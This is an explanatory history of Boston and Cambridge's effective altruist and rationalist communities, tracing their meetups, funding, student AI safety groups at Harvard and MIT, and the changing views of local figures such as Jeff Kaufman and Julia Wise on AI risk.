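# Effective altruists and rationalists in Boston and Cambridge, and their part in AI safety

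## Who are Boston's effective altruists and rationalists, and how did they get started?

Boston and neighbouring Cambridge, Massachusetts, home of Harvard and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), have had groups of effective altruists and rationalists since about 2009. The two movements share many members and some worries, including that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could do enormous harm. For most of the local scene's first decade, AI was one interest among several. From 2022, students in the scene set up groups at Harvard and MIT devoted to AI safety, meaning research, policy and education that aim to prevent harm from advanced AI.

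### Two overlapping movements

Effective altruism (EA) is a movement whose members use evidence and reasoning to work out how to help others most, then act on the answer through their donations, careers or research. In its best-known argument, the philosopher Peter Singer says that if you would ruin a $500 suit to pull a drowning child out of a pond, you should also give $500 when that would save a child in another country. *When Did EA Start?* (Kaufman, 2023) dates the movement's formation to between 2008 and 2012. Much of the early giving went to global poverty. The movement's concern with AI came from longtermism, which Harvard members explained to the student newspaper the *Harvard Crimson* for *What is Going On With Effective Altruism?* (Scott and Wall-Feng, 2023). The members reasoned that people not yet born matter as much as people alive today, and that there will be far more of them,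 so preventing an existential risk (human extinction, or the permanent ruin of humanity's prospects) could do more good than anything else. The philosopher Toby Ord, whose book the Harvard group was reading, put the risk from AI over the next century at 1 in 10, higher than any other.

People disagree about how late this turn came. In the comments under Kaufman's post, one early participant recalls the long-term future being a major theme by the first EA summit in 2013. Another agrees but says longtermism later took a much larger share of the money and the introductory material. Kaufman thinks many people had always agreed that future people matter but saw no practical way to help them until later, though he says he may be generalising from his own case.

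The rationalist community consists of people who gather around the websites LessWrong and Astral Codex Ten (formerly Slate Star Codex) to improve their reasoning. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the blog Overcoming Bias, spun LessWrong off from it in 2009, according to Asterisk's *Rat Traps*. He also ran the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley nonprofit devoted to AI safety, according to *The Rise of Silicon Valley’s Techno-Religion* (2025). The rationalists were therefore concerned with AI from the start, rather than coming to it through charity, though some members cared about it more than others. Krakovna, a Boston member, wrote in an early LessWrong comment that caring about "friendly AI" was a significant part of the group's identity, but that people like herself, who cared more about reasoning skills, were still welcome. The community also has internal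 critics. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* faults its founding texts for implicitly promising that whoever masters their art of thinking can join a small elite shaping humanity's future, a promise the author flatly rejects.

### Meetups and dinners

Readers of Overcoming Bias were meeting at MIT before LessWrong existed. *Boston-area Meetup* (2008), a notice for the evening of 18 November, lists three hosts: Michael Vassar, the MIT graduate student Owain Evans, and Dario Amodei, then a graduate student at Princeton and now chief executive of the AI company Anthropic. The first LessWrong meetup in the area followed on 11 October 2009 in a Cambridge coffee shop. People whose job was to worry about AI were present from the beginning, but as guests. *Boston Area Less Wrong Meetup* (2009) lists visitors from the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then named, among the confirmed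 guests. Vassar, the institute's president, announced in *Less Wrong / Overcoming Bias meet-up groups* that he would visit Boston that November, and a second meetup took place that month.

By April 2010 the locals had decided they didn't need visitors to hold a meetup. *Boston area meetup April 18* set a regular date, the third Sunday of each month. The gatherings were small, and the organiser considered a turnout of seven in September 2010 a great success. *Cambridge Less Wrong Meetup Sunday Sep 19* records talk of artificial general intelligence, synthetic biology and nootropics (substances taken to sharpen thinking). Two years later the group was meeting twice a month at MIT, according to *Meetup : Cambridge, MA third-Sundays meetup* (2012).

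Boston's effective altruists met over dinner at the home of Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise, a married couple who began inviting people over to talk about doing good. Wise was a social worker, and Kaufman was a programmer who joined Google in 2012 to earn money to give away. Giving What We Can's *Jeff Kaufman* dates his part in organising the Boston meetup to 2011. The name "effective altruism" was not yet settled, and the couple's invitation for July 2012, *Boston MA*, advertised an evening on "optimal philanthropy". By then, some of their earlier guests had left for New York.

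The dinners' format has hardly changed. Baron and Beal, two local organisers who reviewed Boston EA's activities in 2018, describe Wise cooking, guests breaking into small groups to discuss whatever interests them, and an introductory question-and-answer session for newcomers. The dinners became monthly in late 2018, and Wise was still inviting "old hands and newcomers" to them in 2026 (*Dinner and discussion Sun June 14*). AI was one subject among many. Ajeya Cotra, a later guest, was then working on how to estimate when transformative AI might arrive (*Backyard dinner and discussion with Ajeya Cotra*). Kaufman himself changed careers in 2022 to work on pandemic prevention.

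### Recruiting at Harvard

Ben Kuhn, who studied mathematics at Harvard, is a well-documented example of someone those dinners influenced. Singer had spoken at his high school, and Kuhn had found his argument easy to defend in debates but too demanding to act on. In *How Philosophy Made My Life Awesome*, Kuhn (2013) credits Kaufman and Wise with changing his mind. In 2012 the couple lived on $11,000 and donated $50,000, and they still had time for music, museums and potluck dinners. Kuhn began donating and ran a campus group called Harvard High-Impact Philanthropy, later renamed Harvard Effective Altruism.

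Over two years, Kuhn and a co-president, John Sturm, built the group from one member to a board of ten, and scores more students came to its talks. Early on, three hours of pitching at the student activities fair brought in only one person who came to more than one meeting. Kuhn thought this was because students could tell he was embarrassed by the group's aim, which sounded crazy to him. He later did much better by walking up to people in a dining hall, holding out a dollar bill and asking which of three charities should get it.

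Famous speakers helped less than one might expect. Singer's talk overflowed a 350-seat room, but Kuhn, in *Thoughts on outreach*, had the sense that most of the audience took little interest in anything else the group did. The group built its core through the Philanthropy Fellowship, a series of talks and private dinners with the speakers, open only to students who applied and promised to attend. The organisers turned almost nobody away, but they required an application partly because, as Kuhn explains in *Student group notes #6*, people value a group more when it seems hard to get into. Attendance still fell in both semesters, and the group lost touch with many of the first term's fellows.

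The dollar-bill game was also an experiment. A computer showed some students three global poverty charities, and others one poverty charity, one "meta" charity (which works to support other giving) and one charity working on existential risk. Kuhn reports that students who saw the mixed list were significantly less likely to leave an email address. The experiment could not separate the effect of the existential-risk charity from that of the meta charity, and leaving an email address is a rough measure of interest, so the result is only suggestive. It is consistent with the group's autumn fundraiser, which went entirely to the top picks of GiveWell, a charity evaluator.

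Kuhn suspected that his best methods in the early Harvard group worked by finding students who already had a latent interest, and he doubted that trying to create interest in other students was much use.

### Citadel and the Future of Life Institute

Some of the rationalists, meanwhile, had moved in together. Victoria Krakovna, who had come to Boston in 2011 for a doctorate, visited a rationalist house in New York, felt "ridiculously envious", and proposed starting one at a Boston meetup. In September 2013 she and several others moved into a seven-bedroom apartment in Somerville, next to Cambridge, and named it Citadel. Krakovna describes weekly sessions on goals and habits, prediction markets, and shiny gems that residents awarded one another for helping out or trying something new. The LessWrong meetups, by then held every Sunday, moved there too. *Meetup : Cambridge, MA Meetup* (2013)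 lists conversation, a presentation of 30 to 60 minutes, more discussion, then dinner at a restaurant. Citadel also hosted meetups on AI safety, machine learning and writing, according to Baron and Beal.

That autumn Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, and Max Tegmark, a physicist at MIT, visited the house and met Krakovna. The three of them founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) with Meia Chita-Tegmark and Anthony Aguirre. FLI is a nonprofit that works to reduce existential risks, especially those from AI. FLI's *Our history* dates the founding to May 2014, when it held a launch event at MIT. CSER, a centre with similar aims in Cambridge, England, reported in *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) that the actor Alan Alda chaired a panel of scientists at the event, on subjects ranging from personal genetics to AI.

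Only one of the five founders, Krakovna, clearly came out of the local scene. Tegmark worked in the area but did not start out in its meetups. The fullest account is *Case Studies Highlighting CFAR's Impact on Existential Risk* (2017), by the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), a nonprofit that teaches reasoning techniques at workshops. According to CFAR, Tallinn, Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark attended a workshop in March 2013 and got to know the Boston rationalists only that autumn. Tallinn, Tegmark and Aguirre had already worked together on a conference in 2011, and by 2013 they and Chita-Tegmark wanted to do more about existential risk.

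The scene's larger contribution was labour. Volunteers ran the institute at first, with Krakovna coordinating them, as Future of Life Institute's *About us* confirms. They included Boston rationalists and people from universities and EA groups, and Citadel was a hub for their work. They did much of the work of launching the organisation and planning its January 2015 conference in Puerto Rico, where AI researchers from universities and companies met people working on safety. Elon Musk then gave $10 million for AI safety research, which FLI distributed as grants.

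Krakovna guessed that without the rationalists, FLI would probably not have taken the form it did, and there might have been no conference in January 2015. She thought some of the founders would most likely have started another project against existential risk. These guesses are weaker evidence because CFAR collected them from its own alumni to demonstrate its value. FLI gives the same account of the volunteers and Krakovna's role, so those claims are more reliable. They also fit with what she says in Future of Life Institute's *Victoria Krakovna*, that the rationality community convinced her during graduate school that AI safety mattered. She later joined the safety team at the AI company DeepMind.

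Citadel closed in 2017. Baron and Beal say it was caught between the landlord and the city's housing authorities. A smaller house lasted a year, and an attempt to start a third house failed. The reviewers described the community around Citadel as "currently defunct", although rationalist meetups have since revived.

### Boston in 2018

With Citadel gone, most of the activity was in student groups. Harvard had an undergraduate group and active groups in four of its twelve graduate schools. The MIT group was younger and its organisation had been uneven, but by 2018 it was large and busy. That year, group leaders from the two universities worked together for the first time, on a one-day EA conference at MIT, and they kept coordinating afterwards.

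In 2018 Harvard undergraduates launched their main recruiting tool, the Arete Fellowship, an introductory course in EA. Stephen Casper, one of the undergraduates, largely designed it. The organisers selected fellows from those who applied. For nine weeks, fellows did about an hour of reading a week and met weekly to discuss it. At Harvard, Casper personalised each acceptance letter and tried to have dinner with every fellow. The course also ran at MIT, Duke and the University of Houston, and 13 students from nearby Wellesley College completed MIT's version.

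At MIT, 68% of fellows finished. In a survey, 85% of the finishers expressed interest in working with the course or MIT's EA group later. Baron and Beal rightly attach an "obvious selection bias warning" to the second figure, since students who disliked the course could quit before the survey. Even if every finisher answered, only about 58% of all who started are known to be interested, and saying so did not commit them to doing the work. Harvard's survey drew too few replies to use, though the reviewers say many of its fellows went on to join EA projects there.

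AI was a small part of the community's activity. MIT's group ran a technical reading group on AI safety, and Harvard Law School also had an AI safety reading group. FLI, the only explicitly EA nonprofit in Boston, did little research in-house and had no immediate plans for further grants. Baron and Beal otherwise found hardly anyone around Boston doing technical research on AI safety, and few people studying AI strategy. They also thought MIT had fallen behind Stanford and Berkeley in machine learning, and that the most promising researchers were going to California as a result.

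Two insiders made this judgement with contributions from nine others, and they did not base it on a count of researchers or jobs. But they hoped to build Boston up as an EA hub, so they had little reason to make it look worse than it was. They wrote that the scene ran entirely on people's spare time, that its student leaders left at about the time they had learned the work, and that it had too few local organisations to employ its graduates. Many of the most talented members eventually took jobs in other cities, especially in the San Francisco Bay Area.

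## How did EA outreach at Harvard and MIT turn into AI safety groups?

The Harvard AI Safety Team (HAIST) grew directly out of EA recruiting. For a full semester, campus organisers had given away copies of *The Precipice*, Toby Ord's book on existential risk, and had run reading groups and weekly dinners. In spring 2022, four years after Baron and Beal found almost no technical AI safety work around Boston, Harvard undergraduates Xander Davies and Fiona Pollack founded HAIST to train people for that work. The organisers emailed individual invitations to people they knew were interested in AI safety, and nearly everyone they invited joined. About three months later the group had at least 15 active members, almost all of them seriously considering careers in the field.

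The organisers gave much of the credit to the earlier outreach, which had supplied them with people to invite. HAIST deliberately invited students with the latent interest that Ben Kuhn had thought worth finding, and admitted only those who were considering a career in alignment (making AI systems pursue the goals their designers intend). It is hard to say whether the semester of books and dinners created that interest or whether the students already had it.

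### An interesting problem

Harvard already had groups that recruited through altruism. HAIST's founders thought a group devoted to AI could have a narrower aim and still attract people with a wider range of motives. They wanted members to see AI safety as one of the most interesting problems, as well as one of the most important, so they filled the website and meetings with research and said little about human extinction. They also focused on research because discussing and doing it gave members skills and credibility they would need to get jobs, and because they thought the mood was healthier when people worked on a frightening problem instead of just talking about it.

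Davies told The Harvard Crimson that he came across the arguments about AI risk after he began doing machine learning research, and that he wanted HAIST to be the intellectual community he had lacked at the time.

When HAIST expanded that autumn, its organisers advertised on the mailing lists and Slack channels of advanced mathematics and computer science classes, and asked friends in those classes to message their classmates. They thought the technical pitch worked well and urged other universities to copy it. But they did not report trying the altruistic pitch on similar students, so their judgement is based mainly on how many good applicants they got.

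### Dinner and silent reading

HAIST met on Monday evenings from 5:30 to 7:30, with dinner. Members read in silence for about half of each meeting, usually from printed copies, so everyone had just read the text when the discussion began. Early topics included interpretability, or working out what happens inside a neural network, and how to get an AI to report what it knows.

The organisers used the same format for an introductory course, which they adapted from a curriculum by Richard Ngo, a researcher at OpenAI. HAIST had already run a version in spring 2022 with reading at home, as in the Arete Fellowship. Davies and his fellow organiser Sam Marks thought reading in the session worked better. They extended the course from Ngo's seven 90-minute meetings to ten two-hour meetings, and later published a version with eight meetings. Some participants read slowly, so Marks wrote a guide for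 facilitators on which texts to cut.

All but one of the facilitators had done research on the subject of their group, and most were doctoral students. The organisers used the first groups to meet each week to test the readings, and tried to replace any that went badly before the other groups reached them.

### Autumn 2022

At the start of the autumn term, about 15 Harvard and MIT students were meeting weekly to read papers. By the end of the term there were two large organisations, HAIST and MIT AI Alignment (MAIA). More than 230 people applied for the introductory course, and about 130 of them enrolled, in 13 groups that met weekly. About 60 were still attending near the end of the term.

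The first drop is partly due to the organisers' high bar for admission. The second is due to heavy attrition. The organisers later put attrition at around 40%, lower than these numbers imply, perhaps because they were then counting only Harvard's groups. MIT's Arete course kept 68% of its fellows in 2018. Two smaller courses on AI governance (how governments and companies should control the technology) together kept 14 of their 15 participants.

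The organisers also ran two retreats, which 85 different people attended, including facilitators, research mentors and guests from OpenAI, Anthropic and the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research. The organisers thought the retreats were unusually valuable. Several people at each said they had become significantly more likely to pursue a career in AI safety or a related field, though people leaving a retreat tend to be enthusiastic.

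More than a dozen organisers each spent over ten hours a week on the groups, and several worked on them almost full-time. They paired 20 students with research mentors and opened an office for HAIST near campus.

The organisers were frank about what went wrong, especially at MIT, where far more people dropped out. They suspected this was because MAIA started its programme later, had no office and moved between classrooms, and because fewer friends took part together. They also wondered whether MIT students disliked reading groups. They planned to address all these possible causes at once, which would make it hard to learn which one mattered.

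The organisers made other mistakes at both universities. The popular material on interpretability came in the seventh and eighth weeks, after many participants had left. The research programme started only in late October, so most of its students did little research. The organisers also spent so much effort on beginners that they neglected experienced members, especially at MIT, and they sometimes didn't know which of them was responsible for a task.

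### Paid staff and grants

In late 2022, Davies, Kuhan Jeyapragasan, Trevor Levin and a fourth colleague formed the Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative (CBAI), a nonprofit to support the two student groups and increase the number of people working on AI risk. It began with a winter course in machine learning and advertised for full-time staff. Paid staff could retain some of the knowledge that used to be lost whenever student leaders left.

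Most of the known money came from Open Philanthropy (renamed Coefficient Giving in 2025), a foundation that Cari Tuna and the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz largely finance. Some of it reached AI safety through EA organising. In February 2022 the foundation recommended $75,000 for Pollack's work with Harvard's effective altruists. She told Scott and Wall-Feng that she had spent about $14,000 of it on HAIST, with the foundation's approval.

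Larger grants followed. Open Philanthropy first paid for a temporary HAIST office through the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), which runs EA conferences and supports local groups. Longterm Wiki's *Centre for Effective Altruism — Harvard AI Safety Office*, a copy of the grant record, dates this grant to August 2022. Later grants went to CBAI. Good Ventures, Tuna and Moskovitz's foundation, lists the two largest in *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — General Support for MIT AI Alignment* and *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative — Student AI Safety Groups*.

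| Date | Amount | Purpose | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| August 2022 | $250,000 | One-year office for HAIST, through CEA | Open Philanthropy |
| January 2023 | $284,629 | Machine learning courses in Berkeley and Cambridge; student research | Longterm Wiki |
| Undated | $387,741 | Outreach and teaching, including the student groups | Open Philanthropy |
| After February 2023 | $151,678 | Lease of an office for HAIST | Open Philanthropy |
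| After March 2023 | $550,000 | AI safety education for Harvard students | Open Philanthropy |
| December 2023 | $612,470 | MAIA's running costs and office | Good Ventures |
| After December 2023 | $78,000 | Workshop for organisers of university groups | Open Philanthropy |
| October 2024 | $1,170,000 | Running costs of both student groups | Good Ventures |
| May 2025 | $140,000 | Conference on artificial general intelligence | Longterm Wiki |

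The grants to CBAI in this table total about $3.4 million. Grantable's *Cambridge Boston Alignment Initiative Inc*, which draws on tax filings, records $3.5 million from three funders in 2023 and 2024. These figures overlap, so adding them would count some money twice.

### The office in Harvard Square

In August 2022 Open Philanthropy recommended a far larger grant than any of these, $8,875,000 over five years, to lease and refurbish an EA office for around 50 people, according to Good Ventures. Levin was one of four volunteers who had found the space. In *Do you want to work in the new Boston EA office at Harvard Square?*, Ahmid and Michel (2022) announced that the office would open in the first half of 2023, with one part for student outreach and the other a shared workplace for professionals. They argued that nowhere else had two of the world's top five universities within two miles,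 and that a very good office would bring committed effective altruists into daily contact with talented students.

CEA signed the lease and began preparing the space. Levin told Scott and Wall-Feng that Open Philanthropy then notified CEA that the grant was under review. When their article appeared in spring 2023, CEA was trying to sublease the office to get the money back. Neither organisation answered the reporters' questions about it.

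Levin's account seems to conflict with the foundation's records. Open Philanthropy's *Effective Ventures Foundation USA — Harvard Square Coworking Space* lists another $7,644,020 for the same office in April 2023, the same spring in which he described the attempt to sublease it. The recipient was the same organisation, which Open Philanthropy says had since changed its name from CEA to Effective Ventures. The second grant may have replaced the first. If it added to the first instead, the commitment came to about $16.5 million.

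The builders finished the office. Corgan, the firm that designed it, describes a café, a podcast studio, a meditation room and a sofa in the style of a conversation pit, all built to a "near-vegan" standard for materials, in *Effective Ventures Harvard Square Renovation*. Columbia Construction places the office in the Abbot Building. According to LoopNet's *The Abbot*, a "brand new" furnished office in that building, also with a café and podcast studio, came up for sublease on 31 October 2024. This is very probably the same office, though the listing doesn't name the tenant and gives a floor area about 2,400 square feet larger than Corgan's figure.

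The office then nearly became an AI safety centre. In *Interested in working from a new Boston AI Safety Hub?*, Topaz and Covarrubias (2025) asked who would work from a 24-room office in Harvard Square, which matches the 24 offices and meeting rooms in the sublease listing. They had not yet committed to leasing it. There is no sign that the hub opened or that the effective altruists moved in, and it is not publicly clear how the lease ended.

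### What students criticised

Scott and Wall-Feng asked whether this spending fitted a movement that tells people to make every dollar count. In 2022, part of an Open Philanthropy grant had paid for a weekend for Arete fellows and the university-wide EA group at a venue that charged about $5,000 a night. The weekend included workshops, games and a hot tub. Jōsh Mysoré, who had completed the fellowship, asked what was "effective" about the group spending so much on space, food and socials.

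The organisers had worried about this too. After the retreat, they asked guests how uncomfortable the spending had made them. When members discussed names for the Harvard Square office, Levin wanted to leave out "EA" because a smart-looking central office would invite charges of hypocrisy, though he thought people who made such charges hadn't considered how good offices help productivity.

Levin, who was co-president of the university-wide EA group, compared retreats with the money companies spend on recruitment. He said some problems are "much more talent-constrained than money-constrained", and AI safety is an extreme case because so few people work on it. He denied that he was starting with money and looking for ways to spend it. He argued that retreats can greatly speed up people's commitment to EA, by as much as 100 times in one of his estimates, and he guessed that several members had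 joined because of a retreat.

Levin's argument gives a good reason to spend on recruiting, but it doesn't show that an expensive venue recruits better than a cheap one, or that the people who came would otherwise have chosen different careers. He was also defending work he had helped to plan.

Zazie Huml, one of the undergraduate EA group's four board members, had a different complaint. When Huml joined, the group had no major project in global health or development, although the Arete course taught both subjects. "It was only focused on longtermism and AI," Huml recalled. Nikola Jurkovic, the group's president, replied that the group tried not to favour any problem unfairly and aimed to give people facts and tools to decide for themselves. He guessed that more of its members worked on AI than on anything else. He also pointed out that other campus groups covered subjects such as animal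 welfare.

Jurkovic's guess about the numbers largely supports Huml's account. But someone in the group had told Huml that resources would be available to anyone who took the initiative, and Huml later led several global health projects there, including a study of lead exposure in poorer countries. So members could pursue other causes, but a newcomer who cared about poverty could easily have left before finding that out.

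HAIST was not formally an EA organisation. It did share members with the EA group, and EA funders paid many of its bills.

### The groups in 2026

By March 2024 HAIST had become the AI Safety Student Team (AISST). Harvard still did not officially recognize it, according to Harvard Magazine's *Strategic Planning* (2024), and a philanthropic donor was paying for its office and operations. Its teaching has changed little. For its summer 2025 courses, AISST still offered two-hour meetings with a meal and silent reading, and asked only online participants to read beforehand. In spring 2026 it ran one introductory course on technical work and another on policy, and students could take both, according to AISST's *Introductory Technical AI Safety Fellowship*. Members also get weekly meetings and 24-hour access to an office.

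The group now works more closely with the rest of the university. In spring 2025 it organised a series of talks with Harvard's Berkman Klein Center, which studies the internet and society, according to the centre's *Student Leaders In AI*. It also worked with the centre on the conference on artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work.

MIT AI Alignment (MAIA) has overcome its weak start. In October 2026 it advertised more than 300 active members and over 1,300 people on its Slack, though it doesn't define "active" and accepts members from outside MIT. Its introductory course lasts eight weeks. Members get free computing power and an office; the founders had blamed early losses on not having a room. The group's *About MAIA* page names Coefficient Giving as a funder, CBAI as its parent organisation and Max Tegmark, the co-founder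 of the Future of Life Institute, as faculty adviser. The page introduces MAIA as a club for people "worried about human extinction due to AI", whereas the founders preferred to lead with interesting technical problems.

CBAI has become a research organisation in its own right. Its founders had stepped back from daily work by 2024. Grantable lists Jeyapragasan as president and Levin as secretary that year, each working an hour a week. CBAI launched a summer fellowship in 2025, then announced up to 15 paid places in Harvard Square from February to April 2026. The next summer programme was to give 30 fellows nine weeks of mentoring, a $10,000 stipend, housing and up to $10,000 in computing credits, according to AI Safety Tracker's *CBAI Summer Research Fellowship 2026*. CBAI planned to quadruple its staff during 2026, according to its job advert *Workshops and Events Lead*. Another of its adverts,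 *Program Lead, AIxBio*, offered at least $110,000 a year for someone to start a fellowship on AI and biosecurity.

In spring 2023, Jurkovic guessed that 20 to 50 students regularly took part in Harvard's undergraduate EA group, and one of the Arete course's leaders estimated that about 40 students had joined the course the previous autumn. At about the same time, The Harvard Crimson reported that HAIST had 35 members and roughly 50 more students in its introductory course. HAIST was barely a year old but already about as large as the EA group, which had been recruiting for a decade. Comparable figures for 2026 are missing, and it is unclear how active the Harvard and MIT EA groups still are.

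## What do the scene's writers, conferences and meetups say and do about AI risk?

Older members of the Boston scene were slower to support work on AI risk than the students who founded HAIST. Jeff Kaufman and Julia Wise, the couple behind the EA dinners, started out donating to fight global poverty and doubted for years that work on AI risk was a good use of money. Both have written about how their views changed.

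### Kaufman's summer of interviews

Kaufman argued for giving to global poverty in *Global Poverty I* (2015), a talk at an EA conference in San Francisco. He stressed how much a dollar can do in poor countries and how important it is for donors to get feedback on whether their help is working. He thought work on existential risk did badly by that standard.

In July 2017 he set aside about a month to look into AI risk. He explained in *Superintelligence Risk Project* (2017) that he didn't think anyone really knew why people who gave it high priority disagreed so sharply with mainstream machine learning researchers, who saw little point in working on it yet. He read most of what people recommended and then interviewed researchers on both sides. Those who helped him included Victoria Krakovna and Dario Amodei, both familiar from the scene's early meetups.

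Kaufman reported in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update* (2017) that most machine learning researchers seemed to think artificial general intelligence (AGI) was too far away for anyone to know what it would be like or to make progress on its safety. Bryce Wiedenbeck, who taught AI at Swarthmore College, agreed that AGI was possible and could be a serious problem. But he told Kaufman, in *Conversation with Bryce Wiedenbeck* (2017), that the systems leading to AGI would look very different from current ones. He therefore doubted that two recent safety papers would help, though he thought both were good machine learning. One described how a system could learn its goals from human preferences. Companies later used that method to train chatbots, so it proved more relevant than he expected.

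Kaufman at first guessed that the two sides disagreed mainly about how far off AGI was. He wrote in *Superintelligence Risk Project Update II* (2017) that by the third week he had decided this was wrong. The researchers also disagreed about how capable existing systems were and whether anything people did now could influence later systems.

His conclusions appeared that September, in the last post of the series. Kaufman accepted the basic worry that people find it very hard to specify what they care about. He borrowed one explanation from Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley. When a system's goal depends on only some of the variables it controls, the system will often push the others to extreme values if that helps it reach the goal even slightly. If people care about one of those other variables, the result could be terrible. Kaufman also described a game that makes the same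 point, in which one player proposes a goal for an AI and the other explains how single-minded pursuit of it would produce a world nobody wants.

He was much less sure what to do about it. The best-known approach, MIRI's, was to work out a theory of how an advanced AI should reason and make decisions. Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy had set out the case for this work, though he had doubts about it. The argument is that people may be unable to intervene once an AI is capable enough. Designers who lack a satisfying account of how it should reason will probably make many mistakes, and even a small one could be catastrophic, so they should understand what they are doing before they build it.

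The researchers Kaufman interviewed mostly disliked this approach, because they didn't believe theory could advance without tests on real systems. Michael Littman of Brown University complained that the deductions were consistent with one another but nobody had checked them against the world. He argued that if we can't tell whether something is progress, it probably isn't. Kaufman largely agreed. Reading academic computer science papers had already made him doubt that theory did much for engineering.

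Kaufman thought better of research that tried to make existing systems safer, for instance by showing how a neural network represents concepts. He considered this work directly useful if human-level AI was close, but saw a weaker case for it otherwise. Although early work might lay foundations, later researchers would have better tools and would know which systems mattered. He leaned towards waiting, but saw two reasons for some people to start early. AI might improve with little warning, and the world would then need researchers who already knew the subject. He also worried that machine learning researchers, many of whom disliked MIRI's work and Elon Musk's public comments, would decide that safety wasn't their job.

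He was "not convinced that AI risk should be highly prioritized", but he wasn't convinced that it shouldn't be, either. He thought AGI was still quite far off and wanted the number of people working on safety to grow slowly and steadily. He said a better answer would require understanding machine learning much more deeply than he did. Five years later, the Harvard and MIT groups took on the field building he had thought most valuable, but they grew far faster than he had recommended.

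### From Google to pandemics

Kaufman had rejoined Google in 2017 to earn money to donate. He left in June 2022 for the Nucleic Acid Observatory, a project that looks for new pandemics by sequencing the genetic material in wastewater. By then EA had much more money, so he thought donations mattered less compared with direct work. He also thought some work on existential risk now offered the feedback he had found lacking, since someone building a detection system can see whether it detects things.

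His friends had some influence too. In late March 2022 a conversation with EA friends started him thinking about a change. One of them, who worked at the EA careers organisation 80,000 Hours, wrote two days later to suggest biosecurity as a field where he could do useful work in person in Boston. He started the new job eleven weeks later.

AI is a large part of why he considers the work urgent. In *Out-of-distribution Bioattacks* (2023) he argued that a biological attack by an individual or small group could one day kill everyone, although the deadliest so far, the anthrax letters of 2001, killed five people. Technology keeps reducing the knowledge and resources an attacker needs, and future AI models could supply expertise that the attacker lacks. That changes who might attack, because a few people sincerely believe the world would be better without humans. They would have no interest in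 a small attack, which would only cause suffering, so past attacks are a poor guide to what they would do if they could cause extinction.

This answers the objection well but doesn't establish how big the risk is, because Kaufman gave no estimate of how many people hold such views and would also be careful and determined enough to act on them. His proposed defences don't depend much on that number. They include screening orders for dangerous genetic material, stopping AI models from helping attackers, better protective equipment, and early detection, which is his job. Protective equipment and early detection would also help against natural pandemics.

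### Giving the money away sooner

By 2025 Kaufman no longer thought AGI was far off. In *Front-Load Giving Because of Anthropic Donors?* (2025) he argued that Anthropic had many employees with views close to EA, who might soon be able to donate billions of dollars if the company went public. He therefore suggested that donors with similar aims give early, while funding for their causes was still scarce.

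Kaufman and Wise had donated half their income since 2014. In *Donating 80% While It Still Counts*, published in May 2026, Kaufman explained why they had drawn on savings to give 81% for 2025. The sum was smaller than in his Google years because he now earned much less. He expected savings to improve the couple's lives only if the world stayed roughly normal, which he thought was becoming less likely as AI improved. If AI went very badly, savings would be mostly useless, and if it went very well, the world would be so rich that he wouldn't need them.

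In 2024 Kaufman gave about a 10% chance that AI, war or some other major event would make life hard to predict by 2026. In 2026 he gave about a 55% chance that the world would change substantially by 2028. That included 10% for futures so bad that neither he nor his readers would be around, 10% for very good ones, and 35% for futures that were strange without being clearly good. He warned readers not to put much weight on these figures. They are also bolder than the public forecast he linked to in support of the claim that transformative AI is coming "very quickly". That forecast gave about a 20% chance that it would take at least ten years.

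The argument is easier to act on for someone with Kaufman's finances. He calculated that the couple could pay off their house and still have about $1 million, and they also rent out parts of the house. One reader replied that the post had made them slightly anxious about their own, far smaller, retirement savings. Another was moved and said it was an answer to people who wonder whether those who warn about imminent AI risk take their own beliefs seriously. The post is good evidence that Kaufman does, though his sincerity doesn't affect whether the forecast is right.

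In June 2026 Kaufman decided to make political donations his main form of giving. He and Wise had backed Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate who had worked on pandemic preparedness, and who lost. From that loss, Kaufman (2026) concluded in *Coming Around To Political Donations* that donors should check early whether voters like a candidate. He later gave to Alex Bores, a New York state legislator who had already won an election and who wrote the RAISE Act, a law on large AI developers.

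Campaign finance law finally persuaded Kaufman, because it makes an ordinary donor's money unusually useful in politics. Most charitable money can't legally go to candidates, including much of what Anthropic's employees are likely to give, and a billionaire faces the same limit per candidate as he does. He found the decision "kind of depressing", because it took him further from helping the world's poorest people, who would clearly benefit from the money.

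Kaufman has no plans to leave the area. When a reader asked whether he would move somewhere safer, he said he could do the most to prevent a disaster from Boston, and that he really likes living there. His team in Cambridge's Kendall Square processes more than 50 billion pairs of genetic sequences a week from wastewater and nasal swabs. In June 2026 it was hiring engineers to cut the processing time from about twelve hours to two.

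### What persuaded Julia Wise

Wise first read about AI risk on LessWrong in the summer of 2011 and disliked the idea of spending money on it. In *Messy personal stuff that affected my cause prioritization* (2022), she recalls telling herself that a badly designed AI might end everything, but that there was so much suffering in the world that she wasn't sure this would be so bad, and that she didn't know what anyone could do about it. She now thinks she resisted the idea because she was committed to global health and didn't want a competitor for the money. The only concrete option seemed to be donating to MIRI, whose work she didn't understand, and the people involved all seemed to be "California tech guys", which wasn't her culture.

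In 2017 a friend and colleague of Wise's became very worried that advanced AI might arrive soon. The friend had once worked at an early version of MIRI, but she was also a former civil rights lawyer from Detroit who had pledged to give to charity, and Wise felt she was one of her own people. Wise began to take the risk seriously. When she looked again at what could be done, there were more projects than in 2011, including AI policy work that she found easier to follow.

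She also noticed that when she was depressed, she felt more strongly that many lives contain more bad than good, though she didn't claim to know which of her impressions was accurate. Having children gave her a gut feeling that it was extremely important for them to live long and healthy lives.

Her change of mind made her more willing to donate to AI safety, but many others were also more willing, and she saw little obvious work that still lacked funding. She continued to give to global health and to building the EA community, and started encouraging other people to consider work on global catastrophic risks.

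In Wise's account of 2017, she reconsidered an argument about AI that she already knew because someone she trusted was afraid. She mentions no new argument, and she doesn't present any of this as a good way to make decisions. In hindsight, she thinks she should have taken her annoyance at "AI people" as a sign that some of her thinking came from group loyalty. Her account is little evidence of how dangerous AI is, but it does suggest that the first people to promote an idea can put others off for reasons unrelated to its merits.

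### Conferences

CEA held its EA Global conference in Boston in 2017, 2023 and 2024. Local organisers ran EAGx Boston, part of a related series, in 2022. In 2025 CEA held its autumn conference in New York instead.

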